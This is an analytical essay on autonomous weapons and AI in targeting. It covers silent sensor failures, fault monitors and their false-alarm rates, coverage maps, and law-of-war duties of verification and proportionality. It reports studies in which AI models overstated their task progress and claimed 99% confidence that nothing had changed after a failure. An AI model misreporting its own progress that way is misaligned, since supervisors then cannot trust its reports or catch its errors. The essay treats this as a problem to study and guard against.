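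The analyst's mistake is clearer. He or she passed on the chatbot's answer without properly checking it against the manifest. Keating calls this a textbook case of automation bias. Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former Air Force intelligence officer, told him that bad intelligence officers had always failed to ask where their data came from. She said AI made it easier to be confident while knowing less about the source.

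The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Readers might have been cautious about raw output from a chatbot, but the usual format gave them reason to think that an analyst had weighed the evidence. Each office that forwarded the report could then make it seem more credible without adding any information. According to CNN, different parts of the military use different AI systems and have no common standard for verifying their output.

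Haste seems to have mattered less, because the officials still had time to look again. Boarding a ship takes preparation, and the planes could turn back. The Minab planners had no such opportunity once the missiles were close to the school. The ship may also have received more scrutiny because it was Chinese, and a mistake might have brought a confrontation with a nuclear power. A single building on a list of 1,000 is unlikely to get the same attention. The public learned of this case only because four people talked to reporters, so nobody outside the military can say how many similar false reports went uncorrected.

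Officials stopped the boarding by going back to the intelligence that the report was based on. That worked because the chatbot had introduced the error when it interpreted the intelligence. The same check would probably have failed at Minab, because an officer who traced the proposal to its source would have found a target database entry that still described a naval facility.

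## What makes these failures easier to catch?

Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship because they could go back to intelligence that did not contain the chatbot's mistake. Most remedies for silent failures similarly give supervisors information that the failure has not affected. Supervisors also need reports that distinguish a search that found nothing from a search that never took place.

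### "Not found" and "could not look"

The Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, has published plans for robot missions that distinguish an unsuccessful search from a malfunction. *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) includes a plan for a drone to look for a sailor who has fallen overboard. The plan has one outcome for finding the sailor, another for not finding him, and a separate branch for hardware or software failure, in which the drone runs a diagnosis. The diagram also includes the instruction "Log and report all search information". In a more detailed version, the robot halts and then prepares for recovery if it has completed its work, deploys a beacon if it cannot operate, or awaits orders if it has an unexpected problem.

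*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a report funded by the arms maker Raytheon, describes missions in which every phase ends in success, failure or exception. If the launch succeeds, for example, the robot goes on to the next phase. If it fails, the robot tries to fix the problem, and after an exception it holds and waits for instructions. The school's researchers had planned only for success and failure until they wanted to build ethical limits into the software. They then added exceptions because a robot that stops at such a limit has neither done its task nor failed at it in the ordinary way.

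To see why the outcomes matter, suppose there is a 50% chance that the sailor is in the area. A working drone has a 90% chance of finding him if he is there, but one drone in five breaks down before it has searched anything. In 1,000 such searches, the drones would send these reports:

| Report | Number of reports | Sailor is in the area after all |
|---|---|---|
| "Not found", after a complete search | 440 | 40 (9%) |
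| "Equipment failed" | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| The same message for both | 640 | 140 (22%) |

If a drone sends the same message when it finds nothing and when it fails to search, the captain cannot tell an area with a 9% chance of containing what he is looking for from one with a 50% chance. He may send the next drone back over water that the first one searched well, and neglect an area that nobody has searched. A commander about to strike a building would face the same problem if "no civilians found" could also mean that the camera had failed. A log of where the drone flew and which sensors were working also lets later planners recalculate the chance of detection when they learn of a fault.

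Brutzman and colleagues also list reasons for ending a repeated search, such as low power, a deadline, damaged equipment or further passes that no longer improve the search. The drone's report would be more useful if it included the reason, because a drone that stopped with a low battery may have left half the area unsearched.

The researchers had run the sailor mission only in simulation when they published. Some of their default rules could also hide the difference between outcomes again. In the school's plans for tracking a lifeboat and fighting pirates, if a planner defines no failure branch for a step, the mission continues after a failure as it would after a success. If the planner defines no exception branch, an exception goes to the mission's general exception branch or, if there is none, to the failure branch. A planner who forgot a branch could therefore send a robot to the next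 step after a search that never took place. Where an attack may follow, it would be safer for the robot to halt and ask a human by default.

The robot can take the equipment-failure branch only if it detects the failure. A drone with a frozen camera and no self-check would still report "not found".

### Software that checks for faults

A self-check can turn a silent failure into a reported one, but only if its designers decide in advance what should happen next. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) sets out what they need to specify for each check. For a frozen camera, the details might look like this:

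| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| The assumption | The camera is sending new pictures. |
| The signal and how often to check it | Compare each picture with the last one, twice a second. |
| The threshold | Two seconds without a change while the drone is moving |
| The response and its deadline | Within one second, hover and mark everything since the last new picture as unsearched. |
| Who decides what to do next | The supervisor, who can restart the camera or recall the drone |

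This check takes little effort and would catch the frozen camera, but not a working camera in fog. Detecting that the software has overlooked someone is much harder.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tried to do this for a system that detects road users with a laser scanner. Their monitor tracks activity inside the detector's neural network over several successive scans and looks for patterns that tend to accompany misses. They tested it on 6,019 scans from 150 drives. In 918 of these (15%), the detector had missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead. The monitor's designers can adjust its sensitivity. The last column below is derived from the paper's counts and error rates.

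| Scans with a miss that set off the alarm | Other scans that set off the alarm | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

At the most sensitive setting in the table, the alarm goes off for about four scans in five. When it does, the chance that the detector has missed someone rises only from 15% to 18%. Yatbaz and colleagues accept that the monitor cannot work as an alarm by itself and suggest combining it with other evidence.

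Using the detector's own confidence to catch these failures did worse than chance, probably because busy scenes contain both more road users that the detector misses and more that it detects with high confidence.

Self-checks work better when a failure leaves visible evidence. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a monitor that caught 15 of 18 failures in 40 trials of a real robot packing reels and never triggered a recovery by mistake, though 40 trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 14 trials. A robot can detect a reel lying outside its box, but a drone that has overlooked a man has no similar evidence to check.

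Robots that run on general AI models can also report how sure they are, but these reports can be wrong. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) tested eight widely used models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks in a simulated home. In about half the runs, the simulator interfered without any error message, for example by making the robot drop what it was holding. Late in the tasks, all eight models overestimated their progress by 11 to 22 percentage points. When one robot dropped a mop it needed, the model reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed. Another model inferred from the robot's empty hand that it had eaten some bread, which was lying in plain view on the floor.

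The models' confidence was still informative. Given one right and one wrong progress report chosen at random, the best model gave the right one higher confidence 93% of the time and the worst model 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A supervisor could use a model's confidence to decide which reports to check first, but it would be a mistake to skip a report because the model's confidence was 99%.

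ARI, a policy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, argues that a targeting model will make confident errors in an unfamiliar environment, and that neither the operator nor the system can be relied on to notice them in time. The laser scanner results support this for overlooked objects, though the test was on ordinary roads. The household robot test gives some reason to think that confidence can help catch errors, but nobody was trying to deceive the robots.

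A self-check may share the fault it is supposed to find. At Dhahran, a check that converted the time the same way as the rest of Patriot's software would have made the same error and passed. When the models in Yang and colleagues' test wrongly reported progress on one step, they generally became more confident that the whole task would succeed. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) warns that faults early in a perception system spread through its later stages. It proposes using the robot's control commands to help predict what the system should report. If a drone turns left, for example, the scene in its camera should move to the right. A frozen picture would fail that test even if the software kept updating its timestamp.

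### Alarms that nobody answers

False alarms take time to check, and if four alarms in five are false, a busy supervisor will also start to ignore alarms. If a monitor sounds an alarm for 95% of misses but she answers only one alarm in five, chosen at random, she will learn of 19% of the misses. She would do better with a monitor that caught only half of the misses, if it raised few enough false alarms for her to answer every alarm. Suppressing false alarms can be dangerous too, as Uber's car at Tempe showed with its one-second delay, which was meant to avoid them.

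A drone can save the operator's attention by rescanning an uncertain sighting before it requires her to respond. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search-and-rescue system in which the operator sets two confidence thresholds. Above the higher one, the drone waits for her to deal with the sighting. Between the two, it scans the spot further and sends her a low-priority alert, which expires if she is busy. If further scanning does not raise its confidence enough, the drone dismisses the sighting. This works well if the new view is really different, but a drone that scans from the same angle may miss the same person twice. A log of dismissed sightings would let the operator review them before anyone relied on the search.

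Knowing why an alarm went off can also help an operator choose which alarms to answer. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that uses rules a person can read, so a warning could include its cause. But explanations take time to read. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that displays meant to explain an AI system add complexity that can weaken human control.

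### Maps of what is still unsearched

Some of the best evidence on coverage displays comes from medicine. A doctor examining a stomach with a camera on a flexible tube has much the same problem as the drone's supervisor, because folds and curves hide some areas. According to *World Endoscopy Organization Position Statements for Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Diagnosis*, studies have found that these examinations miss between 5% and 26% of lesions.

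Software can recognize each part of the stomach and track which parts the camera has shown. *Current Status of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Systems for Gastric Cancer* describes two randomized trials of such software. In one, the software cut the share of the stomach left unseen from 22.5% to 5.9%. In the other, run at several hospitals, a later version cut it from 9.8% to 5.4%, but the examinations also took longer (5.4 minutes instead of 4.4), which may explain part of the gain.

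Seeing more of the stomach did not reliably help doctors find more disease. *Endoscopic Diagnosis of Chronic Atrophic Gastritis and Early Gastric Cancer* summarizes the largest trial, of 29,514 patients, in which AI cut the number of blind spots from 2.52 to 1.07. Doctors found tumours in 1.42% of patients with AI and 1.25% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Because tumours were rare, the trial also cannot rule out a useful benefit. In a smaller trial with repeated examinations, AI reduced the share of missed tumours from 27.3% to 6.1%.

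Experiments with pictures on a screen have been less encouraging. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, tracked the eyes of 109 people searching pictures for a faint shape and showed them which areas they had not looked at. Only one of their six experiments found a benefit, and it disappeared when they repeated that experiment with more frequent targets. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, found a similar result.

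The difference probably lies in why people missed things. In the one experiment that seemed to show a benefit, the display highlighted areas that people had barely looked at, but the target was in one of those areas in only about 8% of the pictures that contained a target. The display could do little to help people who had looked at the target without recognizing it. A doctor cannot recognize a tumour that the camera has never shown, so a coverage map should help most with places that the sensor has missed.

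The map also needs to show how well the drone searched the places it reached. *Active Learning in Robotics* (2021) criticizes planners who treat covering an area as enough to find what is there. A better map of the commander's building would mark the rooms the drone never entered and show an estimated chance of detection for the others. The software should calculate this chance from the pictures it received, not from the planned route. Then, if the camera failed halfway through, the second half would stay marked as unsearched. In the earlier example with even tracks, sending a working drone through that half would reduce the chance that people were still inside from 21% to 8%.

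A coverage map can also be wrong. The software in the first stomach trial identified blind spots with 90.4% accuracy, according to *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve the Quality Control of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*. At that rate, a map of 20 rooms would show about two incorrectly. If the building plan omits the cellar, the map will omit it too, and a supervisor who sees every room marked as searched may stop looking for gaps.

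### A second look from something different

When the drone's camera could not see into half the hiding places, a second flight that found no one left a 20% chance that people were inside the building. If, instead of flying the drone again, the commander sent a sensor that had a 63% chance of detecting people in any hiding place, and its errors were unrelated to the camera's, finding no one would leave a 10% chance.

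Using two different fault detectors can also catch failures that one would miss. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot with one detector for erratic movements and another for steady movements that fail to achieve the goal. Together they found 18% more failures than either did alone. The gain is smaller when both detectors depend on the same part. Two sensors on one drone may share a battery, a link and a position reading, and if that reading is wrong, both will scan the wrong building.

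Software can also take a second look at the target just before a strike. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, drew on several thousand cases in which military operations harmed civilians. They suggest programs that would alert the crew when:

- people enter the area around a target while the crew is concentrating on the target itself
- a new picture differs from the one that planners used to estimate the harm to civilians
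- the vehicle that the crew is tracking is no longer the one they started with
- a building carries a protective symbol such as a red cross.

These are proposals, and even a good program will miss cases it wasn't designed to check. At Minab, comparing new pictures with the planners' old ones might have revealed no change, because both may have shown a school.

### Planted targets

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, so software at many airports adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, and afterwards tells the screener that it was a test. The airport can then continually measure how many of these planted threats each screener finds. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for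 X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the planted images.

Planted targets can also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, they found 76% of the letters with planted targets and 68% without, and false alarms did not change significantly. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common. But when students looked for two different letters and the experimenters planted only one, they got no better at finding the other. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who sees planted images of men with rifles may get no better at noticing children.

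The tests also have to look real. Screeners judged that 34% of the planted images had been badly inserted or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If a screener spotted all of those images, an overall score of 88% would mean she found only 82% of the realistic threats.

Adding an image to the finished picture tests only the person. Testing the machine as well requires putting a target in front of the sensor. A commander can't place a dummy in an enemy's building, but he can have the drone fly past a warm dummy at its base before and after the search. If the drone detects the dummy both times, the sensor was probably working in between. In the earlier example of a very thorough search with a one in ten chance of a dead sensor, detecting the dummy both times would reduce the chance that people were inside from 4.5% to about 0.4%. The test would not reveal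 a cellar that the sensor can't see into.

A few tests cannot establish a high detection rate. If a drone and its supervisor find 18 of 20 dummies, their true rate could be from about 68% to 99%. To be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in a hundred, they would have to find about 300 dummies in a row. Planted images also pose a risk in a weapon that they do not pose at an airport, because a supervisor might approve an attack on one or dismiss a real person as another test. The system would have to reveal the test before anyone could act on the image.

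### Practice with real failures

Telling people that a machine can fail is not enough. The students whom Skitka warned about missing reports overlooked as many unannounced events as the others did. Hawley proposes that crews practise on difficult cases, which goes further because the crews would experience the failures themselves. An instructor could freeze the camera, leave a room out of the route or load an old map, then measure how long the operator took to notice.

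No published experiment seems to have tested whether such practice helps people notice silent failures in a search. It might well help, since drivers who had taken over from an automated car once were faster the next time, although they usually had an alert. Operators may also learn to expect a failure in every exercise and watch more closely than they would on duty, so instructors would need to mix in many exercises in which nothing goes wrong.

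Trainers should not rely on operators to judge when they are ready. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a robot that explored by itself were as confident in their interventions as experts, with average ratings of 7.0 and 6.8, while people with intermediate experience averaged only 4.2. Yet the novices' interventions were less effective than those of experienced participants, and in some cases the robot did better when left alone. Only 19 people gave ratings, so the exact figures are uncertain.

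Training can also go out of date. Puscas points out that operators need additional training for systems that continue to learn in service, because the machine may no longer behave as it did when they practised with it.

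## When may force be used on the result of a search that may be incomplete?

There is always some chance that the drone missed people in the building, even if the operator is well trained and the drone reports its faults accurately. No treaty sets a limit on how large that chance may be when a commander orders a strike. The law of war gives the commander duties before and during the attack, and most of them depend on what a reasonable commander would do with the same information.

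### The rules for a single attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Four of them bear directly on a search:

1. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking it (Article 57).
2. In case of doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian (Article 50) and presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use (Article 52).
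3. They may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate (Articles 51 and 57). Lawyers call this proportionality.
4. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive (Article 57).

The United States has not joined the Protocol. It generally accepts these rules as customary law, according to *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019), but has read some of them differently. Until 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual said that commanders had no legal duty to presume that people were civilians. The revised manual, which the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) compares with the old one, tells them to presume that people and objects are protected unless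 the available information indicates otherwise. It treats this presumption as the starting point for a good-faith judgement, and says that being a man of military age is not enough to make someone a target. A US Army deskbook quoted by Lawfare says that American forces have no legal duty to presume that objects are civilian. This is hard to reconcile with the revised manual, which mentions houses and schools.

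Even states that have joined the Protocol do not treat every doubt as a reason to hold fire. According to Schmitt and Schauss, the diplomats who drafted it did not settle how much doubt should prevent an attack. The British manual sets the threshold at "substantial doubt" and adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. Schmitt and Schauss argue that there is no fixed threshold and that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable.

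### Does an empty search count as verification?

Suppose the building is a house where, according to good intelligence, the enemy keeps a rocket launcher. The house is then a military target even if a family lives there. But attacking it would be unlawful if the expected harm to the family were excessive, so the commander has to look for civilians too. The drone searches at a coverage of 1 and detects nobody, which leaves a 14% chance that people are inside.

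That report counts towards verification but does not complete it. Schmitt and Schauss write that an attacker who is sure enough of his target to attack it lawfully must still use feasible means to resolve any remaining doubt that is more than speculation. They apply the same low threshold to precautions for bystanders. A 14% chance calculated from a drone's known performance is more than speculation, so the commander must make another check if one is feasible.

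A later weapons treaty defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. The US manual lists as relevant factors the effect on the mission, the risk to the attacker's forces, the likely benefit to civilians, the time and money required, and whether the precaution rules out other courses of action. Schmitt and Schauss consider a precaution infeasible only if its military disadvantage is excessive compared with the civilian harm it might prevent. They reject as extreme some writers' claim that an attacker never has to accept extra risk to his own troops.

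How much another pass is likely to help depends on the sensor. If people could be in a cellar or cupboards that the drone's camera cannot see into, a second flight with the same camera lowers the chance that someone is in the building from 23% to only 20%. Using a different sensor that can reach every hiding place lowers it to 10%. A commander short of time might reasonably refuse to repeat the flight with the same camera and still have a duty to order a search with the other sensor.

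He must also give an effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it. A warning can reach a family that no sensor has found. Schmitt and Schauss mention the Israeli practice of phoning people in buildings that are about to be hit. Warnings work better when the target is a fixed weapons store than when it is a launcher, which the crew could drive away.

Political decisions made years earlier affect what a commander can feasibly check before an attack, including whether there is a current map of where civilians are. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that a US programme begun in 2022 called for such mapping in real time, but that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. The administration may partly restore it, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose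 and Allam, 2026).

If a malfunction left the camera dead from the start, the drone's report verifies nothing, whatever the commander believes, but he has not necessarily broken the law. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) gives the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but whose strike unpredictably causes 15. The attack was proportionate if five deaths would not have been excessive. By the same reasoning, a commander whose camera froze unnoticed halfway through the search may rely on the 14% chance he calculated, even though the true chance was 21%, provided his belief was reasonable. That belief would be hard to call reasonable if his unit had skipped a two-minute test of the camera.

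### Civilians who may not be there

To judge proportionality, the commander has to account for people who might be in the house but probably aren't. Suppose the house is either empty or holds a family of five, all of whom the strike would kill. Experts disagree about how many deaths he should expect. Schmitt and Schauss report the views of two groups, one that drafted the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* on cyber operations and one that drafted a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare.

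| Method of counting | Deaths at a 14% chance | Deaths at a 21% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Count all the harm if it is reasonably expected, and none if it is speculative (most of the Tallinn experts) | 5 or 0 | 5 or 0 |
| Count harm only if it is more likely than not (Harvard experts) | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply the harm by its probability (a minority of the Tallinn experts, and Schmitt and Schauss) | 0.7 | 1.05 |

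Only the third method accounts for how much the frozen camera weakened the search. Under the second, a commander could strike 100 such houses, expect no civilian deaths at any of them, and kill about 70 people. He would still have to take feasible precautions each time, but the proportionality rule would never prohibit the attack. The third method therefore seems the best of the three, although Schmitt and Schauss present it as a way of thinking rather than a formula.

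### What the commander must know about the system

Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, would judge a commander who launches an autonomous weapon by whether he understood its limits. They would expect him to know how accurately it assesses its surroundings, how quickly those surroundings change, and what restrictions its programmers have set.

They do not mention detection rates, but a commander needs one to convert "nobody found" into 14% or any other figure. The rate has to be for detecting the kind of people he is worried about, in a similar building. He also needs to know which rooms the drone missed and whether its sensor was working.

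The law sets no minimum detection rate. A poor search may be enough if nothing better is feasible and the target is about to kill people. Even a good search may be inadequate if a better sensor is available but unused. Schmitt and Thurnher say that an attacker must make full use of any sensors that would improve identification, including those on other aircraft. In their example, a weapon can tell military from civilian aircraft, and using it with the relevant sensors switched off where airliners might be flying would clearly be unlawful. If the sensors have instead failed without anyone noticing, the weapon is just as dangerous, and the legal question is whether anyone should have discovered the fault.

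The result of a search also goes out of date. Schmitt and Thurnher warn that the longer an autonomous weapon operates after a person last adjusted it, the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes, because daily life in the target area may have changed. If people enter one in 20 empty houses every hour, the chance that someone is in the commander's house rises from 14% just after the search to 18% an hour later.

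### Must somebody be able to stop the attack?

Article 57 requires the attacker to cancel an unlawful attack but does not say that a person must be watching. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by Jensen and Sharp, reports that the ICRC and some states believe the law requires at least a human on the loop. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) argues instead that the law requires a competent analysis, but that a human need not do it. Jensen and Sharp still want states to build autonomous weapons that commanders can override, writing that no responsible commander wants a weapon he cannot at least turn off.

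The legal scholar Tim McFarland takes a middle position in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*. He finds no rule in the law of war that requires a particular kind of human intervention. But the law places its duties on people, so the people responsible for a weapon must remain able in practice to carry out those duties. They therefore need enough information about the attack, the weapon and its surroundings, and enough control to change what the weapon does when circumstances change.

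McFarland does not demand constant control, because armed forces already use missiles that nobody can steer after launch and leave mines unattended for long periods. He therefore treats intervention as a way of managing risk, in which the responsible person watches for developments that would make a violation unacceptably likely and responds to them. The risks he lists as peculiar to autonomous weapons include software that fails in conditions its developers did not plan for, and "runaway failure", in which nobody can intervene.

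A silent failure leaves the supervisor without the information McFarland requires, and jamming can take away both that information and her ability to act. In the earlier example, the search munition attacked a false target 8% of the time under a good supervisor, 17% if it lost its link halfway and carried on, and 32% with no supervisor. A commander who expects jamming should plan on a rate closer to 17% than 8%, but McFarland's test sets no threshold for deciding whether 17% is too high.

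His comparison with missiles also fits some weapons better than others. A missile usually flies for minutes towards a target that a person has chosen, so the situation may change little before it arrives. A loitering munition may select its target an hour after launch, from objects nobody had seen at launch. Mines are a closer comparison, but many states have banned anti-personnel mines.

The duty to cancel an attack arises only when the mistake "becomes apparent", regardless of who holds the power to cancel. If the camera freezes and the screen looks normal, the mistake does not become apparent to the supervisor. Having a person on the loop therefore satisfies the wording of the rule but protects no one unless the system can also reveal its failures.

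Criminal law has a similar gap, because an operator who never checks a machine's result may be harder to convict than one who checks it, sees a mistake and does nothing. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, imagines that the aircraft the Patriot crew shot down in 2003 had been civilian. An operator who recognizes such a mistake and deliberately lets the attack go ahead could be guilty of a war crime, but one who trusts the machine too much to notice the mistake may lack the state of mind that the crime requires.

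### Can an autonomous attack comply?

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that an autonomous weapon can be used lawfully because people can make the necessary judgements in advance. Programmers or commanders set limits, and a commander decides whether those limits suit the place where he is sending the weapon. For example, the limits might allow the weapon to destroy a tank if the strike is expected to kill no more than one civilian, and otherwise make it hold fire or request guidance. The software could handle doubt in a similar way, lowering its estimate of the probability that someone is a combatant if the person is the size of a child and raising it if the person fires a weapon.

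Schmitt and Thurnher point out that human judgement also fails. In 1994, American fighter pilots flew close to two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq to identify them, but mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. If an autonomous weapon had better sensors than the alternatives, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths. But Schmitt and Thurnher also accept that an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if one under human control would do less harm to civilians, with no loss of effectiveness and no significant risk to its operator.

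Others argue that autonomous weapons cannot comply with the law, or only rarely could. One of the main arguments Amoroso and Tamburrini list against these weapons is that they could not distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh proportionality or take precautions as the law requires. Schmitt and Thurnher quote Markus Wagner, who thinks such weapons could be lawful only "in the rarest of circumstances". They also quote Jonathan Herbach, who thinks that keeping humans in the loop may be the only way to apply rules that call for subjective judgement. Sharkey demands that a commander be fully aware of the target area when starting an attack, which would rule out relying on most of the searches described here.

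Schmitt and Thurnher have the better argument about the text, which does not require a person to make every judgement at the last moment. But their programmed limits work only if the search works. A weapon that may kill one civilian per tank can apply that limit only to the civilians it detects. If its sensor is dead, it detects none, so the limit will not prevent an attack no matter how many civilians are near the tank.

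To prevent this, the software would have to include the people it may have missed in its estimate of civilian deaths. For the house with the launcher, a limit of one expected civilian death would allow the strike after a complete search (0.7 expected deaths) but not after a search in which the camera froze halfway (1.05). But the software could use the second figure only if it detected that the camera had frozen.

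### Strike now or search again

Suppose the commander can send a second drone, which has a working camera and the same 63% chance of finding the family, independently of the first. The search takes 20 minutes. In that time there is a 4% chance that the enemy will fire the launcher and kill ten soldiers, so the delay causes an average of 0.4 deaths. If the drone finds the family, he will send troops to seize the launcher on foot, which will result in an average of one soldier's death and no civilian deaths. If it finds nobody, he will strike.

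The table shows the expected deaths in 1,000 such cases, in each of which a first drone has reported finding nobody. The commander believes the first drone also had a 63% chance of detecting the family. If its camera froze halfway, the chance was actually 39%.

| | As the commander believes (14% occupied) | If the camera froze (21% occupied) |
|---|---|---|
| **Strike now:** civilians killed | 700 | 1,050 |
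| **Search again:** soldiers killed during the delay | 400 | 400 |
| Soldiers killed seizing launchers | 88 | 132 |
| Civilians killed because both drones missed them | 260 | 390 |
| Total for searching again | 748 | 922 |

Striking now would lead to slightly fewer deaths according to the commander's figures, but the true figures show that searching again would save 128 lives. Searching again becomes the better choice once the chance that the house is occupied passes about 16%, so an overstated detection rate is enough to make striking look better.

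The error does not always change which option is better. If the family had three people instead of five, striking now would lead to fewer deaths on either set of figures, and if it had ten, searching again would. An accurate detection rate is most useful when the options would lead to similar numbers of deaths.

A higher risk to civilians does not always favour another search either. Suppose both drones work but cannot see into half the hiding places. About 227 of the 1,000 houses are then occupied, but the second drone could find the family in only 61 of them. Striking now would kill 1,135 people, and searching again with the same kind of drone would lead to about 1,380 deaths, because the delay gains so little. Searching again with a sensor that could detect people in every hiding place would reduce that to about 960. If the commander had no such sensor, sending troops to every house without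 another search would lead to 1,000 deaths, fewer than either of his other options.

### Why the law is not this sum

The calculation treats a soldier's life and a civilian's life as equal, though no legal rule establishes whether they are. Under it, the option with fewer total deaths is better, even if the difference is one death. But proportionality forbids an attack only when the civilian harm is excessive, which Schmitt and Schauss take to mean a significant imbalance, so a strike may still be proportionate if its total is slightly higher.

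The duty to take precautions can require a second search even when striking immediately would save more lives overall. On the commander's own figures, 488 soldiers would die if he searched again, and 440 civilians would be saved. Because 488 is hardly excessive compared with 440, the second search is feasible on Schmitt and Schauss's reading, and he has to order it even without knowing about the frozen camera. If the delay were much more dangerous, the search might become infeasible, and his mistake about the camera could then also change the legal answer.

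None of the inputs can be justified to the nearest percentage point. The 4% chance of a launch is a guess, and the 30% chance of finding the house occupied may have been one too. The calculation is still worth doing because it shows which guess the decision depends on, and therefore which one to check.

### Fifteen seconds or several weeks

Soldiers at a checkpoint cannot order a second search of a van that is driving towards them. Suppose the van has ignored a stop sign and a flare, and there is a 30% chance that it carries a bomb that would kill ten soldiers and a 70% chance that it carries a family of four. An average of three people would die if the soldiers held fire, compared with 2.8 if they shot. Minimising expected deaths would therefore mean shooting, even though the people in the van are probably innocent.

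Two legal scholars whom Schmitt and Schauss discuss would forbid the shot. Adil Haque requires evidence that clearly favours the conclusion that the person is a lawful target, partly because he considers killing an innocent person worse than failing to stop a killer. Geoffrey Corn would require it to be more likely than not that a civilian was taking part in the fighting. Schmitt and Schauss's approach, which weighs the value of the target against the risk of a mistake, might allow the shot. The British manual gives the soldiers little help. A 70% chance of innocence looks like substantial doubt, but the manual also puts the soldiers' safety above the rule on doubt.

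The Department of Defense said of its 2023 revision that the law does not prevent troops from acting "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment. That is reasonable for the soldier with the rifle, who had only 15 seconds. His commander had more time and could have put out obstacles that slowed the traffic and gave the soldiers 41 seconds.

Commentators disagree about whether the law required him to do so. Article 57 also requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. The Red Cross commentary applies this duty to any activity with a view to combat, which would include setting up a checkpoint. Schmitt and Schauss agree, but note that others think the duty covers only attacks.

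The planners of the Minab strike had far more time, since Central Command reviewed its targets before the war began. The rule on doubt probably did little to protect the school, even though Article 52 mentions schools by name, because the target database gave the planners no reason to think the building was one. The school's protection depended instead on the duty to verify. The building had stood there for years, so the planners would not have lost the target by checking again. Comparing its entry with a public map would have taken minutes and put no soldier at risk, so such a check seems to have been feasible. Whether any individual broke the law depends on what that person knew about the age of the data and which checks they could have ordered. The Pentagon has not published its findings on either point.

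## Is human supervision a sufficient safeguard?

Very few people in this debate think that human supervision alone is enough. Even those most willing to use autonomous weapons also rely on testing, trained staff and careful planning. Their critics want agreed limits on what a weapon may attack, where and for how long, and some want to ban weapons that target people. Others reply that humans already make many of the mistakes people fear from machines.

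### Testing, training and a commander's judgement

Directive 3000.09 puts most of its safeguards before the battlefield. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, describes the 2023 version as highly restrictive. Several under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have to approve the development of an autonomous weapon. Its developers must guard against hacking and loss of control, and show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The people responsible for it must be able to audit it and explain what it does. (The update that the White House ordered in June 2026 could change these requirements.)

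Tests of this kind can reveal many malfunctions, provided that testers use the system as soldiers will. Somebody must then act on the results. Testers discovered that Patriot tended to mistake aircraft for missiles, but nobody acted on the finding.

Deveraux's complaint is that the directive explains how to get a weapon approved but says little about when a commander may use it. He also thinks the argument over humans in and on the loop concentrates on the wrong moment. People design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to launch it, so in his view they are always in control. He proposes four requirements:

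- **Certification.** Those who plan missions for these weapons, or launch them, train and qualify first.
- **Authority.** A commander may launch once a certified staff has planned a lawful attack. Deveraux warns against reserving the decision for officers who are unnecessarily senior.
- **Restrictions.** Some limits, such as those on types of target, could apply generally, but the staff would set most of them for each mission, using a checklist.
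- **Accountability.** Units investigate unintended attacks and share the lessons, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation accidents.

The best argument for this approach is that planners have more time than supervisors. A staff with a day to prepare can find a plan of the building, order a second sensor or choose an emptier search area, while a supervisor can do none of this in the last four seconds before a weapon fires. Armed forces also have long experience with unsupervised weapons, including mines, and Deveraux cites these weapons as precedents.

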